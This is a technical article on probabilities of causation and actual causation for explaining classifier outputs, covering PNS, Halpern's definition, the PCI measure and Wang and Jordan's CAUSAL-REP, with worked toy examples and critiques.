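Redundancy is the trouble with the "either" filter. If an email has a link and requests money, deleting the link leaves the flag in place, and so does deleting the request. A tester who removed one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters. The link's PNS of 0.8 is an average of 1 for emails that do not request money and 0 for emails that do. If the tester happened to use only emails that request money, the link would score zero, although the filter responds to links. (If links and requests always occurred together, observational data could not separate them either, but that is a problem of estimation.)

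The "both" filter flags an email only if it contains a link and requests money. Removing the link from any flagged email would remove the flag, so PN is 1. PS is 0.2 because adding a link produces a flag only if the email requests money, and 20% of emails do. If that share rose to 90%, the link's PNS would rise from 0.2 to 0.9 in this filter and fall from 0.8 to 0.1 in the "either" filter, with no change to either program. PNS therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model, so comparing two models by PNS is fair only if both receive the same inputs.

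The "unless" filter shows suppression, because a known sender removes the flag from every email that requests money. A known sender never causes a flag, so its PNS for "flagged" is zero, the same as for a stray space. Its PN is undefined because the filter never flags an email from a known sender, which leaves no cases to average over. With "not flagged" as the outcome, a known sender has a PN of 0.2, a PS of 1 and a PNS of 0.2. That PNS is the share of reversers for the original outcome, and a tester must check this share as well as the original PNS. With more than two possible outputs, the tester must check each one.

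### A credit score that nobody read

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. The fictional Old Boys' Club Bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. The reason is plainly her gender, since the bank never checked her credit.

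PN does not reflect this. If Alice had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her without looking at it. Her gender and her credit therefore both have a PN of zero. The link and the request for money in the email also each have a PN of zero, but both meet a condition for the flag, whereas Alice's gender prevented the credit check. Philosophers call Alice's case preemption and the email's case overdetermination.

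Adding chance to the rules makes the scores worse. In a second version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men, and rejects anyone it does not check. A man who fails the check still gets a loan 5% of the time, and a woman who passes is refused 10% of the time. Taking Alice's other recorded feature as given, the scores for her rejection are:

| Feature | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.045 | 1 | 0.045 |
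| Credit | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |

If Alice had been a man with bad credit, she would have had a 0.9 chance of a check and then a 0.05 chance of a loan, or 0.045 overall. If she had been a woman with good credit, she would have had a 0.2 chance of a check and then a 0.9 chance of a loan, or 0.18 overall. Her credit therefore gets four times the score of her gender.

Part of this error comes from ignoring evidence. The figures are conditioned on Alice's gender and credit, but not on whether the bank checked her. If the bank's records show that it did not check Alice, the first of Pearl's three steps requires updating on that fact. The PN of her credit then falls to zero, because better credit would not have led to a check. The PN of her gender is then about 0.044, so gender correctly ranks above credit. Urbaniak and colleagues conclude that conditioning cannot solve the problem, but they condition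 only on her gender and credit.

After conditioning, gender still has a score close to zero, although the bank rejected Alice because of her gender. Further evidence about the case would not raise the score much, because 0.044 is the correct probability that she would have received a loan as a man. Whether she would have received a loan as a man is a separate question from what the bank acted on.

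### Holding part of the case fixed

Theories of actual causation address that separate question. They aim to say whether one particular event caused another, as opposed to whether events of one kind tend to cause events of another. An influential version is due to Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A feature, or a set of features, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

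1. The feature and the outcome both occurred.
2. For some choice of other variables, holding those variables at their actual values and changing the feature would have prevented the outcome.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

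In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw was not necessary. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, whichever facts we hold fixed.

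Alice's case works the same way. She did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause of the rejection. Changing her credit never gets her the loan, whatever we hold fixed. The variables we hold at their actual values are called witnesses.

For the email with a link and a request for money, Halpern's definition makes the pair the cause and each feature "part of a cause". Two earlier versions of the definition, which allowed other variables to take values they did not actually have, made each feature a cause by itself. The newer version has the advantage of distinguishing redundancy from conjunction, because it counts each feature in a conjunction as a cause by itself.

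The verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model leaves out whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy and Billy have identical roles. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn a forest, and both occur. Adding a variable for "the match started the fire without lightning" makes lightning the only cause, and the match is no longer even part of a cause. Halpern defends this by arguing that a modeller who includes a mechanism must care about it. That may be reasonable for forest fires, but it means that two auditors of the same bank could reach different verdicts while agreeing on all the facts.

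Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison to make the bodyguard look good, which he would not have done without the antidote, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Halpern considers this unreasonable, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. Yet once we take Alice's bad credit as given, her case has equations of the same form. The antidote guarantees survival and prevents the other way to survive, which is drinking coffee without poison, just as being a woman guarantees rejection and prevents the other way to be rejected, which is failing the check.

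*Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) separates such cases by how normal the imagined situation is. Poisoned coffee without an antidote is abnormal, given how this assassin behaves, so it should not count as evidence that the antidote was a cause. For Alice, somebody must decide whether a man with bad credit who does not fail a check is normal enough to consider, because the equations do not determine this. Theorists have not agreed on a definition either. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, defines preemption and overdetermination without assuming any one theory, and argues that the two main theories in Halpern and Pearl's tradition violate a constraint that any good theory should meet.

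### Probabilistic Causal Impact

Checking for actual causes is also slow, because the number of possible sets of witnesses doubles with each added variable. Urbaniak and colleagues propose a measure called Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI), which replaces the search for one suitable set with an average over many. The user supplies a causal model, a list of suspected causes and a list of possible witnesses. The user also chooses how often the program should draw each combination, and which alternative values it should try. The program then repeats these steps:

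1. Draw values for the random background factors.
2. Draw a set of suspects that includes the feature of interest, and a set of witnesses to hold at their actual values.
3. Draw alternative values for the chosen suspects.
4. Run the model with the suspects at their actual values.
5. Run it again with the alternative values, keeping the same background factors and witnesses.
6. Score 1 if the first run gives the actual outcome and the second does not, and 0 otherwise.

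The last step applies to binary outcomes; for continuous outcomes, the user can score distances instead. PCI is the average score multiplied by the probability that a draw includes the feature of interest. With a single binary suspect and no witnesses, PCI equals PNS.

In the bank example, the suspects are gender and credit, and the only witness is whether the applicant failed a check. The program changes gender, credit or both with equal probability, and holds the witness fixed half the time. The bank also rejected Bob, a man with bad credit.

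| Feature | PNS | PCI without the witness | PCI with the witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's gender | 0.045 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Alice's credit | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.199 |
| Bob's gender | 0 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Bob's credit | 0.860 | 0.228 | 0.119 |

Only PCI with the witness puts Alice's gender above her credit. (The published PCI figures count the two-thirds chance of drawing the feature twice. Following the steps above gives Alice 0.394 for gender and 0.298 for credit, which is the same order.)

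The gap is narrow because the program can change several suspects in one draw. About nine-tenths of the score for Alice's credit comes from draws that also change her gender. If the program changed one feature at a time, gender would score about four times as high as credit. Even an irrelevant feature such as shoe size would get a positive score if it were on the list of suspects, because some draws would change it along with gender. A positive PCI for a single feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature affected the output.

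The theorems that connect PCI to actual causation avoid this problem because they concern whole sets of suspects. They fix the background factors, require the program to try every permitted combination and alternative value, and exclude suspects that other suspects completely determine. A set then has a positive score exactly when changing it, with some witnesses held fixed, can undo the outcome. The actual causes are exactly the sets with positive scores that contain no smaller set with a positive score. Taking the highest-scoring set instead would not work. If either of two features suffices and both are present, the pair is the actual cause, but when the scores are averaged over all background states, a weighting that favours small sets ranks one feature above the pair.

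Urbaniak and colleagues also tested PCI on a synthetic model that combined an ordinary cause, redundant causes, a preempted cause and an irrelevant variable. Its scores agreed with the known answers on all ten checks. Passing a check required a difference larger than sampling noise, but that difference could be small. The checks also come from a single model that the method's designers built, so they show that PCI can handle the textbook patterns but give little evidence of how often it would be right elsewhere.

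PCI was clearly faster than exact enumeration of actual causes in a benchmark with a 60-minute limit. Enumeration failed at about 17 variables, while a version of PCI that scored only necessity kept working up to between 73 and 145 variables, depending on its settings. It identified causes correctly more than 85% of the time up to about 60 variables. However, the benchmark's regular structure favours sampling. In the worst case, finding a rare but decisive set of witnesses takes as long by sampling as by enumeration.

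People disagree about whether a preempted cause deserves any score. In a well-known example, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and another empties the canteen. Suppose tests show that the traveller died of cyanide. Pearl calculates the probability, given the evidence, that each act was an actual cause, which is 1 for the poisoning and 0 for emptying the canteen. PCI gives the poisoning 1/3 and emptying the canteen 5/24. Urbaniak and colleagues count the score for emptying the canteen as an advantage, because the second enemy seems partly to blame, but it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to know what killed the traveller. The score is 5/24 rather than 0 because the program allows for the possibility that the poisoner did not act, although the poisoner did.

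PCI's main limitation is that the user must supply a causal model, with equations for every variable and a distribution for the background factors. Different equations can fit the same data equally well. If the outcome is a label, someone must model how the world produces it. If the outcome is a trained model's output, the program supplies the equations, but it may not contain anything that corresponds to "failed a credit check". Urbaniak and colleagues ran PCI on a commercial model that estimates house prices, and its results differed from those of SHAP. The run shows that the method is practical at that scale, but not that its scores are correct, because nobody knows the right attribution for that model.

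### Rare outcomes

PNS can also be close to zero for a feature that explains an outcome very well, if the outcome is rare. Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, study explanations of events such as technical failures. They use an explanation score from earlier work:

explanation score = 1 − log P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) / log P(Y = 1)

The explanation score is 1 if the cause makes the event certain and 0 if it leaves the event's probability unchanged. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a trillion, and a cause raises this to one in a hundred. Making the event certain would mean raising its probability by twelve factors of ten, and the cause raises it by ten, so the score is 10/12, or 5/6. But PS is about 0.01, because the cause usually fails to produce the event. PNS is at most 0.01, because it cannot exceed P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

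PN is almost 1. Haghighat and Janzing prove that, without confounding and with a cause that makes the event more likely:

PN ≥ 1 − P(Y = 1)^(explanation score)

Here the right-hand side is 1 minus one in ten billion. Other causes could have produced the event, but they are so unlikely that one would hardly ever be present in the same case. The bound can also be useful for less extreme events. If an event occurs once in 148 cases and the explanation score is only 1/5, PN is still at least 0.63.

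They consider PS of minor relevance because it describes cases in which neither the cause nor the event occurred, whereas they want to explain an event that did occur. This is a good reason to ignore PS when investigating a failure, but not when predicting whether adding a feature will produce an output.

Rarity also affects conjunctions. Suppose an event needs two independent conditions, with probabilities of one in a billion and one in ten. Both have a PN of 1, like the match and the oxygen in Pearl's fire example. The explanation score is 0.9 for the rarer condition and 0.1 for the more common one. PS ranks them in the same order, at 0.1 for the rarer condition and one in a billion for the other, but 0.1 seems low for a condition that makes the event a billion times more likely.

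The same problem arises when a model's output is rare. Suppose a fraud detector flags one payment in a million without a certain feature and one in a hundred with it. Nearly every flagged payment with the feature would have passed without it, but the feature's PNS is only about 0.01, so a tester might wrongly conclude that the feature hardly matters.

### What scoring sets of features can repair

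Scoring features together solves the problems of redundancy and conjunction. The link and the request for money have a joint PNS of 1 in both the "either" filter and the "both" filter, because each filter flags every email when both features are present and none when both are absent. Telling the two filters apart still requires the single scores. "Absent" must mean that both features are gone, because if removing one were enough, the pair would look unnecessary in the "either" filter, just as "dog's face and four legs" did for the label "dog".

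The drawback is the large number of sets. In an election that Halpern discusses, the winner gets 17 of 19 votes. No single vote was necessary. The smallest groups that could have changed the result by switching sides have eight voters, and there are 24,310 such groups. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which Urbaniak and colleagues describe, summarizes these groups by giving each voter a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other votes that would have to change before this one became decisive. Each of the 17 voters gets 1/8. In the email with a link and a request for money, each of those two features gets 1/2.

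Testers can handle suppression with a second calculation for the opposite outcome, without testing sets of features. For rare outcomes, they should report the probability of necessity (PN) or the explanation score alongside the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), because adding features to the set helps only if the missing conditions are among the features they can change.

Calculating PNS for sets of causes does not solve Alice's problem. In the version of the bank example with chance, her gender and credit have a joint PNS of 0.9, because the bank always rejects women with bad credit and accepts 90% of men with good credit. The joint PNS helps identify what would have to be different for her to get a loan, but it does not distinguish her gender from her credit score, which nobody read. To separate them, a measure must hold fixed the fact that the bank did not check her credit,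 which is possible only in a model that includes the check as a variable.

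## Estimating the probabilities for a learned representation from observational data

Every rule was given in the bank example, but nobody can write down the rules by which annotators turn a photograph's pixels into the label "dog". Wang and Jordan's method, first posted in 2021 and published in revised form in 2024, needs only the inputs and their labels to score a representation. The outcome is always the label, so a high score does not show whether any trained classifier uses the feature.

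### Scores for a representation

A representation Z = f(X) turns an input X, such as the pixel values X1 to Xm, into a shorter list of numbers. Pearl's definitions need a cause that is either present or absent. Wang and Jordan therefore take one picture at a time, with representation z and label y, and count the cause as present when Z equals z and the outcome as present when Y equals y:

PNS = P(Y would be y if Z were set to z, and Y would not be y if Z were set to another value)

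PS, Wang and Jordan's measure of non-spuriousness, and PN, their measure of efficiency, change in the same way. When Z can take many values, "another value" is ambiguous, so they draw the alternative at random from the values other than z, in proportion to how often each occurs. To score a representation on a whole dataset, they multiply the PNS of all the data points. A thousand pictures with a PNS of 0.99 each give a product of about 0.00004, so the score means little by itself, but it is useful for comparing two representations of the same data, usually on a logarithmic scale.

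A representation with several features also needs a score for each one. The conditional PNS of a feature holds the others fixed:

conditional PNS of Zj = P(Y would be y with every feature at its actual value, and Y would not be y if Zj changed and the other features did not)

Suppose the label is X1 plus some noise, and a representation contains X1 and a slightly noisy copy of it. The pair has a high PNS because changing both features changes the label. The copy contributes nothing to that score, but we can't detect this by changing both features together. If only the copy changes and X1 stays fixed, the label stays the same, so the copy's conditional PNS is low. "Four legs" has a low conditional PNS for the same reason when the representation already contains the dog's face.

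A drawback of conditioning is that when two features are each enough to produce the outcome, each scores zero in any case that has both, as with the link and the request for money in the "either" filter. The probabilities are also hardest to estimate when features are close copies of each other. In a linear regression, for example, a correlation of 0.99 between two features makes the variance of each coefficient about 50 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

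*Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (2024) defines a closely related quantity, the controlled direct PNS, which holds a mediator at a chosen value. The calculation has the same form here, although a dog's face is not a mediator between its legs and the label.

### Setting a feature that has no switch

These scores are undefined until someone specifies what setting f(X) means. Wang and Jordan do not add Z to the causal model as a separate variable, because the pixels determine it completely and many different changes to the pixels can produce the same change in Z. For example, an editor could remove a dog's face from a picture by erasing the dog or by turning its head away, and annotators would respond differently to the two pictures.

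The solution comes from Puli, Perotte and Ranganath (2021), in *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders*. Their example is the total dose of a drug. Doctors can reach the same total with many schedules, so "set the total to 100 mg" does not describe one treatment. A functional intervention settles the matter by drawing a schedule at random from those that have the required total and occur among patients with the same background. For a picture, with C standing for the design that makes its pixels vary together, the steps are:

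1. Draw a value of C from the whole population.
2. Among the inputs with that C and with f(X) = z, draw one at random.
3. Record the label that an annotator would give it.

As a formula:

P(Y | do(f(X) = z)) = Σ P(c) · P(x | c, f(x) = z) · P(Y | x)

The sum (an integral for continuous values) runs over every value c of C and every input x. Using only pictures with f(X) = z would replace P(c) with P(c | f(X) = z). Most pictures with grass come from parks, so parks would get most of the weight. The intervention instead puts grass into parks and streets in the proportions in which they occur in the collection.

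Step 2 draws from existing inputs, so the result depends on the mix of inputs in the collection. In the earlier collection of 100 pictures, 40 show a dog's face, 10 show a dog from behind and 50 show no dog. If all have the same design, removing the face means drawing one of the 60 pictures without a face, and annotators label 10 of those "dog". The rate of "dog" is therefore 1 with a face and 0.17 without one, a difference of 0.83. If 50 of the 60 had shown dogs from behind, the difference would have been only 0.17, even though the annotators apply the same rule to both collections. Wang and Jordan added a discussion of this point to the published version, warning that a feature's score may not hold for data with a different mix of inputs, which limits its use for predicting performance on shifted data.

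### From PNS to rates in the data

Two reductions lead from PNS to something that labelled data can supply. The first is the classical lower bound, extended to features with many values:

PNS ≥ P(Y = y | do(Z = z)) − P(Y = y | do(Z ≠ z))

Wang and Jordan ignore the upper bound because, unlike a high lower bound, a high upper bound does not guarantee a high PNS.

The second reduction replaces each intervention with observed rates. The label depends only on the input, so C provides no further information about the label once X is known. Averaging over the inputs that share a value of C and a value of the feature then gives:

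P(Y | do(f(X) = z)) = ∫ P(Y | f(X) = z, C) P(C) dC

This means comparing the labels of pictures with the same C, then averaging the comparisons over all values of C. In an invented example of 100 pictures, annotators write "dog" whenever there is a face. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the face and the grass as single inputs, as if each were one pixel.

| Setting (C) | Face and grass | Grass only | Face only | Neither |
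|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 36 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Street | 1 | 4 | 9 | 36 |

Of the 50 pictures with grass, 37 have the label "dog", compared with 13 of the 50 without grass, a raw difference of 0.48. Among park pictures, however, the rate is 80% both with grass (36 of 45) and without it (4 of 5). Among street pictures, it is 20% with or without grass. The difference within each setting is 0, so the lower bound on the probability of necessity and sufficiency for grass is 0. For the face, the difference is 1 in both settings, so the lower bound is 1.

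Adjustment is needed even though nothing outside the picture influences both the picture and its label, because grass is only part of the picture. C links the grass to the face, and the face causes the label. Wang and Jordan give a different reason for adjusting, which is that P(Y | X) cannot be learned for every possible X from real images. Neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, so photographs make up a small fraction of the possible arrangements of pixels. If one pixel always equals some function of the others, a predictor can include any multiple of the difference between that pixel and the function without changing its output for any training picture. The data cannot determine which of these predictors is right for other arrangements of pixels.

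The example also shows that the definition of PNS under functional interventions is incomplete. Only C stays fixed when the grass is removed from a park picture, so the new picture may lack the dog as well. The definition gives the distribution of pictures with grass and of pictures without it, but not how the two draws for one case are related. If they are independent, the probability that only the draw with grass gets the label "dog" is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in parks and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on streets. Grass then has a PNS of 0.16 although annotators ignore it. If the dog is instead kept the same in both draws, PNS is 0. Fresh random draws caused the same problem for language models. The lower bound is 0 in either case because it uses only the separate rates of the label "dog" with and without grass, which is a good reason to report the bound instead of PNS.

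### Three conditions on the inputs

Wang and Jordan prove the second reduction under three conditions:

- **Pinpointability:** the input determines C exactly, through a function h(X) that the researcher knows up to a relabelling of C's values.
- **Positivity:** at every value of C, the inputs that the representation uses can take any of the values they take overall.
- **Observability:** those inputs have full support, meaning that every combination of their values can occur.

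If C is known only roughly, adjusting for it removes only part of the spurious association. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 10% of the pictures in the invented collection to the wrong setting. Among pictures marked "park", the rate of "dog" is then 79% with grass and 50% without it, because the few without grass include many street pictures marked wrongly. The gap is the same among pictures marked "street". The supposed lower bound for grass therefore rises from 0 to 0.29, more than half the raw difference, even though many people would consider a 10% error rate low.

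The inputs alone also cannot prove that a researcher has found the right C. *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) establishes a related result for mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the paths it takes. Researchers often compress the covariates into a learned summary first, but no training objective calculated from the covariates alone can distinguish a summary that keeps the information needed for the causal estimate from one that loses it. Wang and Jordan also infer C from the inputs alone. Their assumption is easier to test than the assumption that a summary keeps the needed information, because their C must account for every dependence among the inputs, and any leftover dependence would count against it.

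When positivity fails, the data lack some of the comparisons. If no street picture contained grass, we could not learn from the data how annotators respond to grass on a street. A regression would still return an answer by extrapolating. Puli and colleagues give a simple case in which the feature and the confounder are the same quantity and the outcome is their sum. Any two coefficients that add up to 2 then fit perfectly, including 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 1,000 and −998.

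Puli and colleagues calculate the effect of a functional intervention, once C is known, under a weaker condition than observability. They require only that every value of the feature can occur at every value of C, which is enough because the intervention draws only inputs that the population already contains. Observability matters because, without full support, the calculation cannot distinguish functions that agree on that population. If pixels 1 and 2 are always equal in the training pictures, "pixel 1 is dark" and "pixel 2 is dark" get identical scores, even if annotators look only at pixel 1, but the two features can differ on new pictures where the pixels are unequal.

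Pinpointability and positivity are also in tension. All the pixels together must reveal C completely, but the pixels that the representation uses must leave every value of C possible. Wang and Jordan suggest that this is most plausible for a representation that depends on a few pixels far from each other. It is less plausible for a representation of a dog's face, which takes up hundreds of adjacent pixels.

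### The algorithm and a five-pixel example

The procedure for scoring a given representation is:

1. Fit a factor model to the inputs, without the labels. A factor model explains many correlated variables by a few hidden numbers plus independent noise, which is the structure that the causal diagram assumes.
2. Check that the model leaves little uncertainty about the hidden numbers for each data point, and take their average estimate as that point's C. More hidden numbers usually fit the inputs better but are harder to pin down.
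3. If positivity and observability are also plausible, fit a model of the label given f(X) and C.
4. Calculate the lower bound for each data point by averaging over C, and multiply the results.

For a linear model of the label, with coefficient βj for feature j, coefficient γ for C and noise variance σ², Wang and Jordan derive an approximate score for each feature:

log score of fj ≈ (1/2σ²) · Σ [(βj · (fj − mean of fj))² + 2 · βj · (fj − mean of fj) · γ · (C − mean of C)] + constant

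The sum runs over the data points. The first term is large when the feature varies a lot and has a large coefficient. The second term is large when the feature's contribution to the label rises and falls with C's contribution.

Wang and Jordan illustrate this with 1,000 simulated five-pixel images whose pixels are all strongly correlated. The label is the image's brightness, equal to 0.5 · X1 + 1.0 · X2 plus noise. The representation to be scored has two features. The first, X2, is a cause of the label, and the second, 0.5 · X1 + X4, mixes a cause with a pixel that has no effect. Wang and Jordan fit a factor model with a single hidden number and find that its remaining variance is below 0.01 for every image. They therefore treat C as pinpointed, though they note that the 0.01 threshold is subjective. They then regress the label on the two features and the inferred C, and put the coefficients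 into the formula.

They describe these steps without giving the scores, but the scores are easy enough to calculate for a slightly more specific version. Suppose every pixel has a variance of 1 and every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.96. This leaves the hidden number with a variance of 0.008, so the example passes the check. At a fixed C, raising the second feature by one unit raises pixel 1 by 0.4 and pixel 4 by 0.8 on average, so the label should rise by 0.2. The table below gives the results with unlimited data. Its last two columns show the two terms of the score per image, in units of 1/(2σ²).

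| Feature | Coefficient, true C | Coefficient, inferred C | Feature's own term | Term shared with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 · X1 + X4 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The ranking is right, since X2 scores about twelve times as high as the mixture. But the mixture's coefficient is less than half its true value, even though C passed the check. The inferred C is a weighted sum of the same five pixels, so it contains a little of each pixel's individual variation, which is all the regression can use after adjusting for C. Using several hundred pixels of the same kind would bring the coefficient very close to 0.2, but making the pixels more alike would not help, because their individual variation and the error in C would shrink together. A small remaining variance is therefore weak evidence by itself that C is accurate enough.

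### When the product is not a lower bound

Wang and Jordan state in their main theorem that multiplying the lower bounds on each data point's PNS gives a lower bound on the product of the PNS values. This holds only if none of the individual bounds is negative, because two negative numbers have a positive product.

The bound can easily be negative. Suppose that annotators go by the dog's face but hit the wrong key for 4% of pictures, whatever the picture shows. For a picture of a face mislabelled "not dog", the bound is the rate of "not dog" with a face minus the rate without one, or 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.92. For two such pictures, the product of the bounds is 0.85. The true PNS is 0.04 for each picture, so the true product is 0.0016, and the product of the bounds is not a lower bound but more than 500 times too high. If an odd number of pictures are mislabelled, the product is negative, so it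 is a valid lower bound but a useless one, and it has no logarithm.

Replacing negative bounds with zero, as Kawakami and colleagues do in their formula for PNS, would restore the guarantee. However, a single zero makes the whole product zero, regardless of the other data points. Averaging the bounds would be safer, since the average of valid lower bounds is a valid lower bound on the average PNS.

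The linear formula hides the problem because Wang and Jordan derive it by replacing each factor a in the product with exp(a − 1), which is positive even when a is negative. The two are equal at a = 1, and exp(a − 1) is larger everywhere else, so a useless feature with a factor of 0 gets 0.37. An earlier step in the derivation is accurate only when the factors are close to 0, so the two approximations cannot both be good. The label in this example is also continuous, so the factors are differences between probability densities, not between probabilities.

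The score can still be used to rank features. If the term shared with C is negligible, a feature's score grows with its variance times the square of its coefficient, after adjustment for C and the other features. This is a reasonable quantity to look for, and it may be why the training method built on the score has had some success in tests with planted shortcuts. But the score is not a probability or a guaranteed minimum.

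### Training a representation

Wang and Jordan's training method, CAUSAL-REP, searches for the function f that has the best score. For a representation with d features, it maximizes:

sum over the features of log(lower bound on conditional PNS) + λ · R

R = (1/d) · Σ log(1 − R² of fj on C) − α · (sum of squared weights in f)

R² is the share of a feature's variation that C explains, and λ and α set the strength of the penalties. The conditional version of PNS makes the search less likely to fill the representation with copies of one good feature. The function f can be a neural network, a weighted average of the inputs or a selection of individual inputs. The program must refit the model of the label each time f changes, so training alternates between updating f and refitting that model.

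The first penalty is meant to enforce positivity. It is mild when C explains half of a feature's variation (log 0.5 = −0.7) and grows without limit as that share, R², approaches 100%. But positivity must hold at every value of C, and R² is only an average. If half the pictures are indoors and never show grass, and 40% of the outdoor ones do, positivity fails for the indoor pictures, yet R² is only 0.25 and the penalty is −0.3. A genuine cause can get a much larger penalty. In the five-pixel example, the inferred C explains 97% of the variation in pixel 2, so the penalty is −3.4.

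The second penalty is meant to enforce observability by making f depend on only a few inputs, but because it penalises squared weights, it favours spreading a feature over many correlated pixels. If two pixels are identical, a weight of 1 on one of them gives a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.5 on each gives the same feature with a penalty of 0.5. Choosing f from functions that select individual inputs would limit the number of inputs directly.

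After training, CAUSAL-REP discards C and fits a new predictor of the label from the representation alone. Wang and Jordan reason that the relation between causal features and the label should persist in new data, but the relation between C and the label may not. If a feature is still correlated with C, its contribution to the new predictor will include part of C's association with the label, so this step depends on the first penalty having worked.

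*Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) avoids the search for C by assuming exogeneity and monotonicity, under which PNS is the difference between two observed rates. For grass in the invented collection that difference is 0.48, but it is a reliable estimate of PNS only if exogeneity holds for the features being learned. The training loss counts how often the classifier is wrong and how often it still returns the recorded label after the features have been changed to another value. The second count describes the classifier's output, and no annotator has labelled the changed input, so a low loss is not direct evidence about what causes the label.

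### Causes that disappear into C

Suppose that grass appears in every training picture with a dog's face and in no others. No method could determine from these pictures alone whether the annotators respond to the face or the grass. CAUSAL-REP excludes both features. According to its causal diagram, inputs are independent of each other given C. Two features that use separate pixels and always agree can be independent given C only if neither varies when C is fixed. Both must therefore be functions of C, which violates positivity.

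Using neither the face nor the grass is better than guessing between them, but the user loses the face as well as the grass. The method can also lose a useful feature when there is no spurious one. In another of Wang and Jordan's toy examples, every input is a copy of X1 plus a little noise. The factor model takes X1 as C, so the representation can use only the remaining noise. If X1 determines the label, the method has removed the cause before learning the representation. Wang and Jordan accept that CAUSAL-REP will miss causes that also make pixels vary together, such as backgrounds and textures. They also report that the learned representation can change with the choice of factor model or the strength of the penalties, most often when the causal features are highly correlated with C.

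Taken literally, the diagram excludes far more than backgrounds. The pixels of a dog's face also vary together, since a picture with one ear usually has the other. If all the pixels are independent given C, then C must already record whether there is a face. The table of parks and streets avoided this problem only because it treated the face as a single input. Real factor models are too simple to record every object, so the representation still has something to find. The method can therefore detect a face only to the extent that its factor model has missed it, and it also relies on that model having captured the grass.

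### Labels that do not come from the input

The diagram also assumes that the label comes only from the input. That assumption fails when labels come from biopsy results. It would also fail if annotators could read a caption, because whatever the caption reports could influence both the picture and the label.

One case in Wang and Jordan's own experiments does not fit the diagram, which assumes that the text causes the label. They use reviews from Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp, labelled by the reviewer's star rating. A hotel guest bases both the stars and the review on the stay. Changing "lovely" to "adequate" in the finished text would not change the stars, so the word has a PNS of zero for that label. Unless C happened to capture the guest's opinion, the word would still predict the stars among reviews with the same C, and the calculated bound would be positive. The diagram would be right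 if the label were instead the rating that a reader would guess from the text. Wang and Jordan leave labels that precede the input to future work.

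## Experiments with planted shortcuts and shifted data

Experimenters don't know the true PNS of a feature in an ordinary collection of photographs, so they cannot check an estimate against it. They therefore plant a shortcut, such as a colour or a meaningless word, that matches the label in most of the training data. They add the shortcut after the labels are set, so changing it cannot change a label, and its true PNS for the label is zero. They can then check whether the shortcut's estimated PNS is low, and whether a model trained using PNS estimates stays accurate on shifted data, where the shortcut no longer matches the label.

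Wang and Jordan liken a shifted test set to a "test strip" for spurious features, because a model does worse on it the more it relies on the shortcut. But accuracy on shifted data is evidence about the model's output, and a good result does not prove that the model has a causal representation, even though such a representation would produce one. Suppose most of the dogs on grass also wear collars, and the test data separate dogs from grass but not from collars. A classifier that relied on collars would do well. A classifier that gave every picture the same label would also keep its accuracy, as long as the share of dogs stayed the same.

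### Simulated features and coloured digits

Wang and Jordan's simplest test checks the score itself on two simulated features. The first is present in 40% of cases, and the second is a copy of the first with a proportion p of the values flipped. The label matches the first feature except in a random 20% of cases, where it is reversed. The true PNS of the first feature is therefore 0.8, and the lower bound is 0.6 because it subtracts the 20% of cases that are reversers. The true PNS of the second feature is 0. The bound on conditional PNS, which holds the other feature fixed, correctly marked the second feature as spurious.

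The unconditional bound did not exclude the second feature. When p is 0.1, the label's probability is 0.47 higher with the second feature than without it, and this difference rises to 0.6 as the copy becomes exact. Wang and Jordan consider the rise reasonable because the second feature becomes a better surrogate for the first, but a causal score is supposed to exclude surrogates. The conditional score passed because the simulation supplied the true cause as the feature to hold fixed, which nobody can count on with real data.

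The remaining tests concern CAUSAL-REP, the training method that searches for a representation with a high bound. In one simulation, only two of five features affect the label. Before noise is added, the features have pairwise correlations of 0.95 in the training data and 0.5 in the test data. CAUSAL-REP explained more of the label's variation in the test data than ordinary linear regression, and came close to a regression that used only the two causes.

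Wang and Jordan coloured images of handwritten 3s and 8s red or green so that each colour predicted one digit in training and the other in the test. They compared CAUSAL-REP with a neural network trained directly on the labels and with the representation from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. CAUSAL-REP had the best accuracy once the correlation between colour and label in training exceeded 0.5. Its accuracy stayed near the theoretical maximum even at a correlation of 0.9, while that of the other two fell quickly. Changing the number of hidden variables in its factor model from 16 to 256 made little difference.

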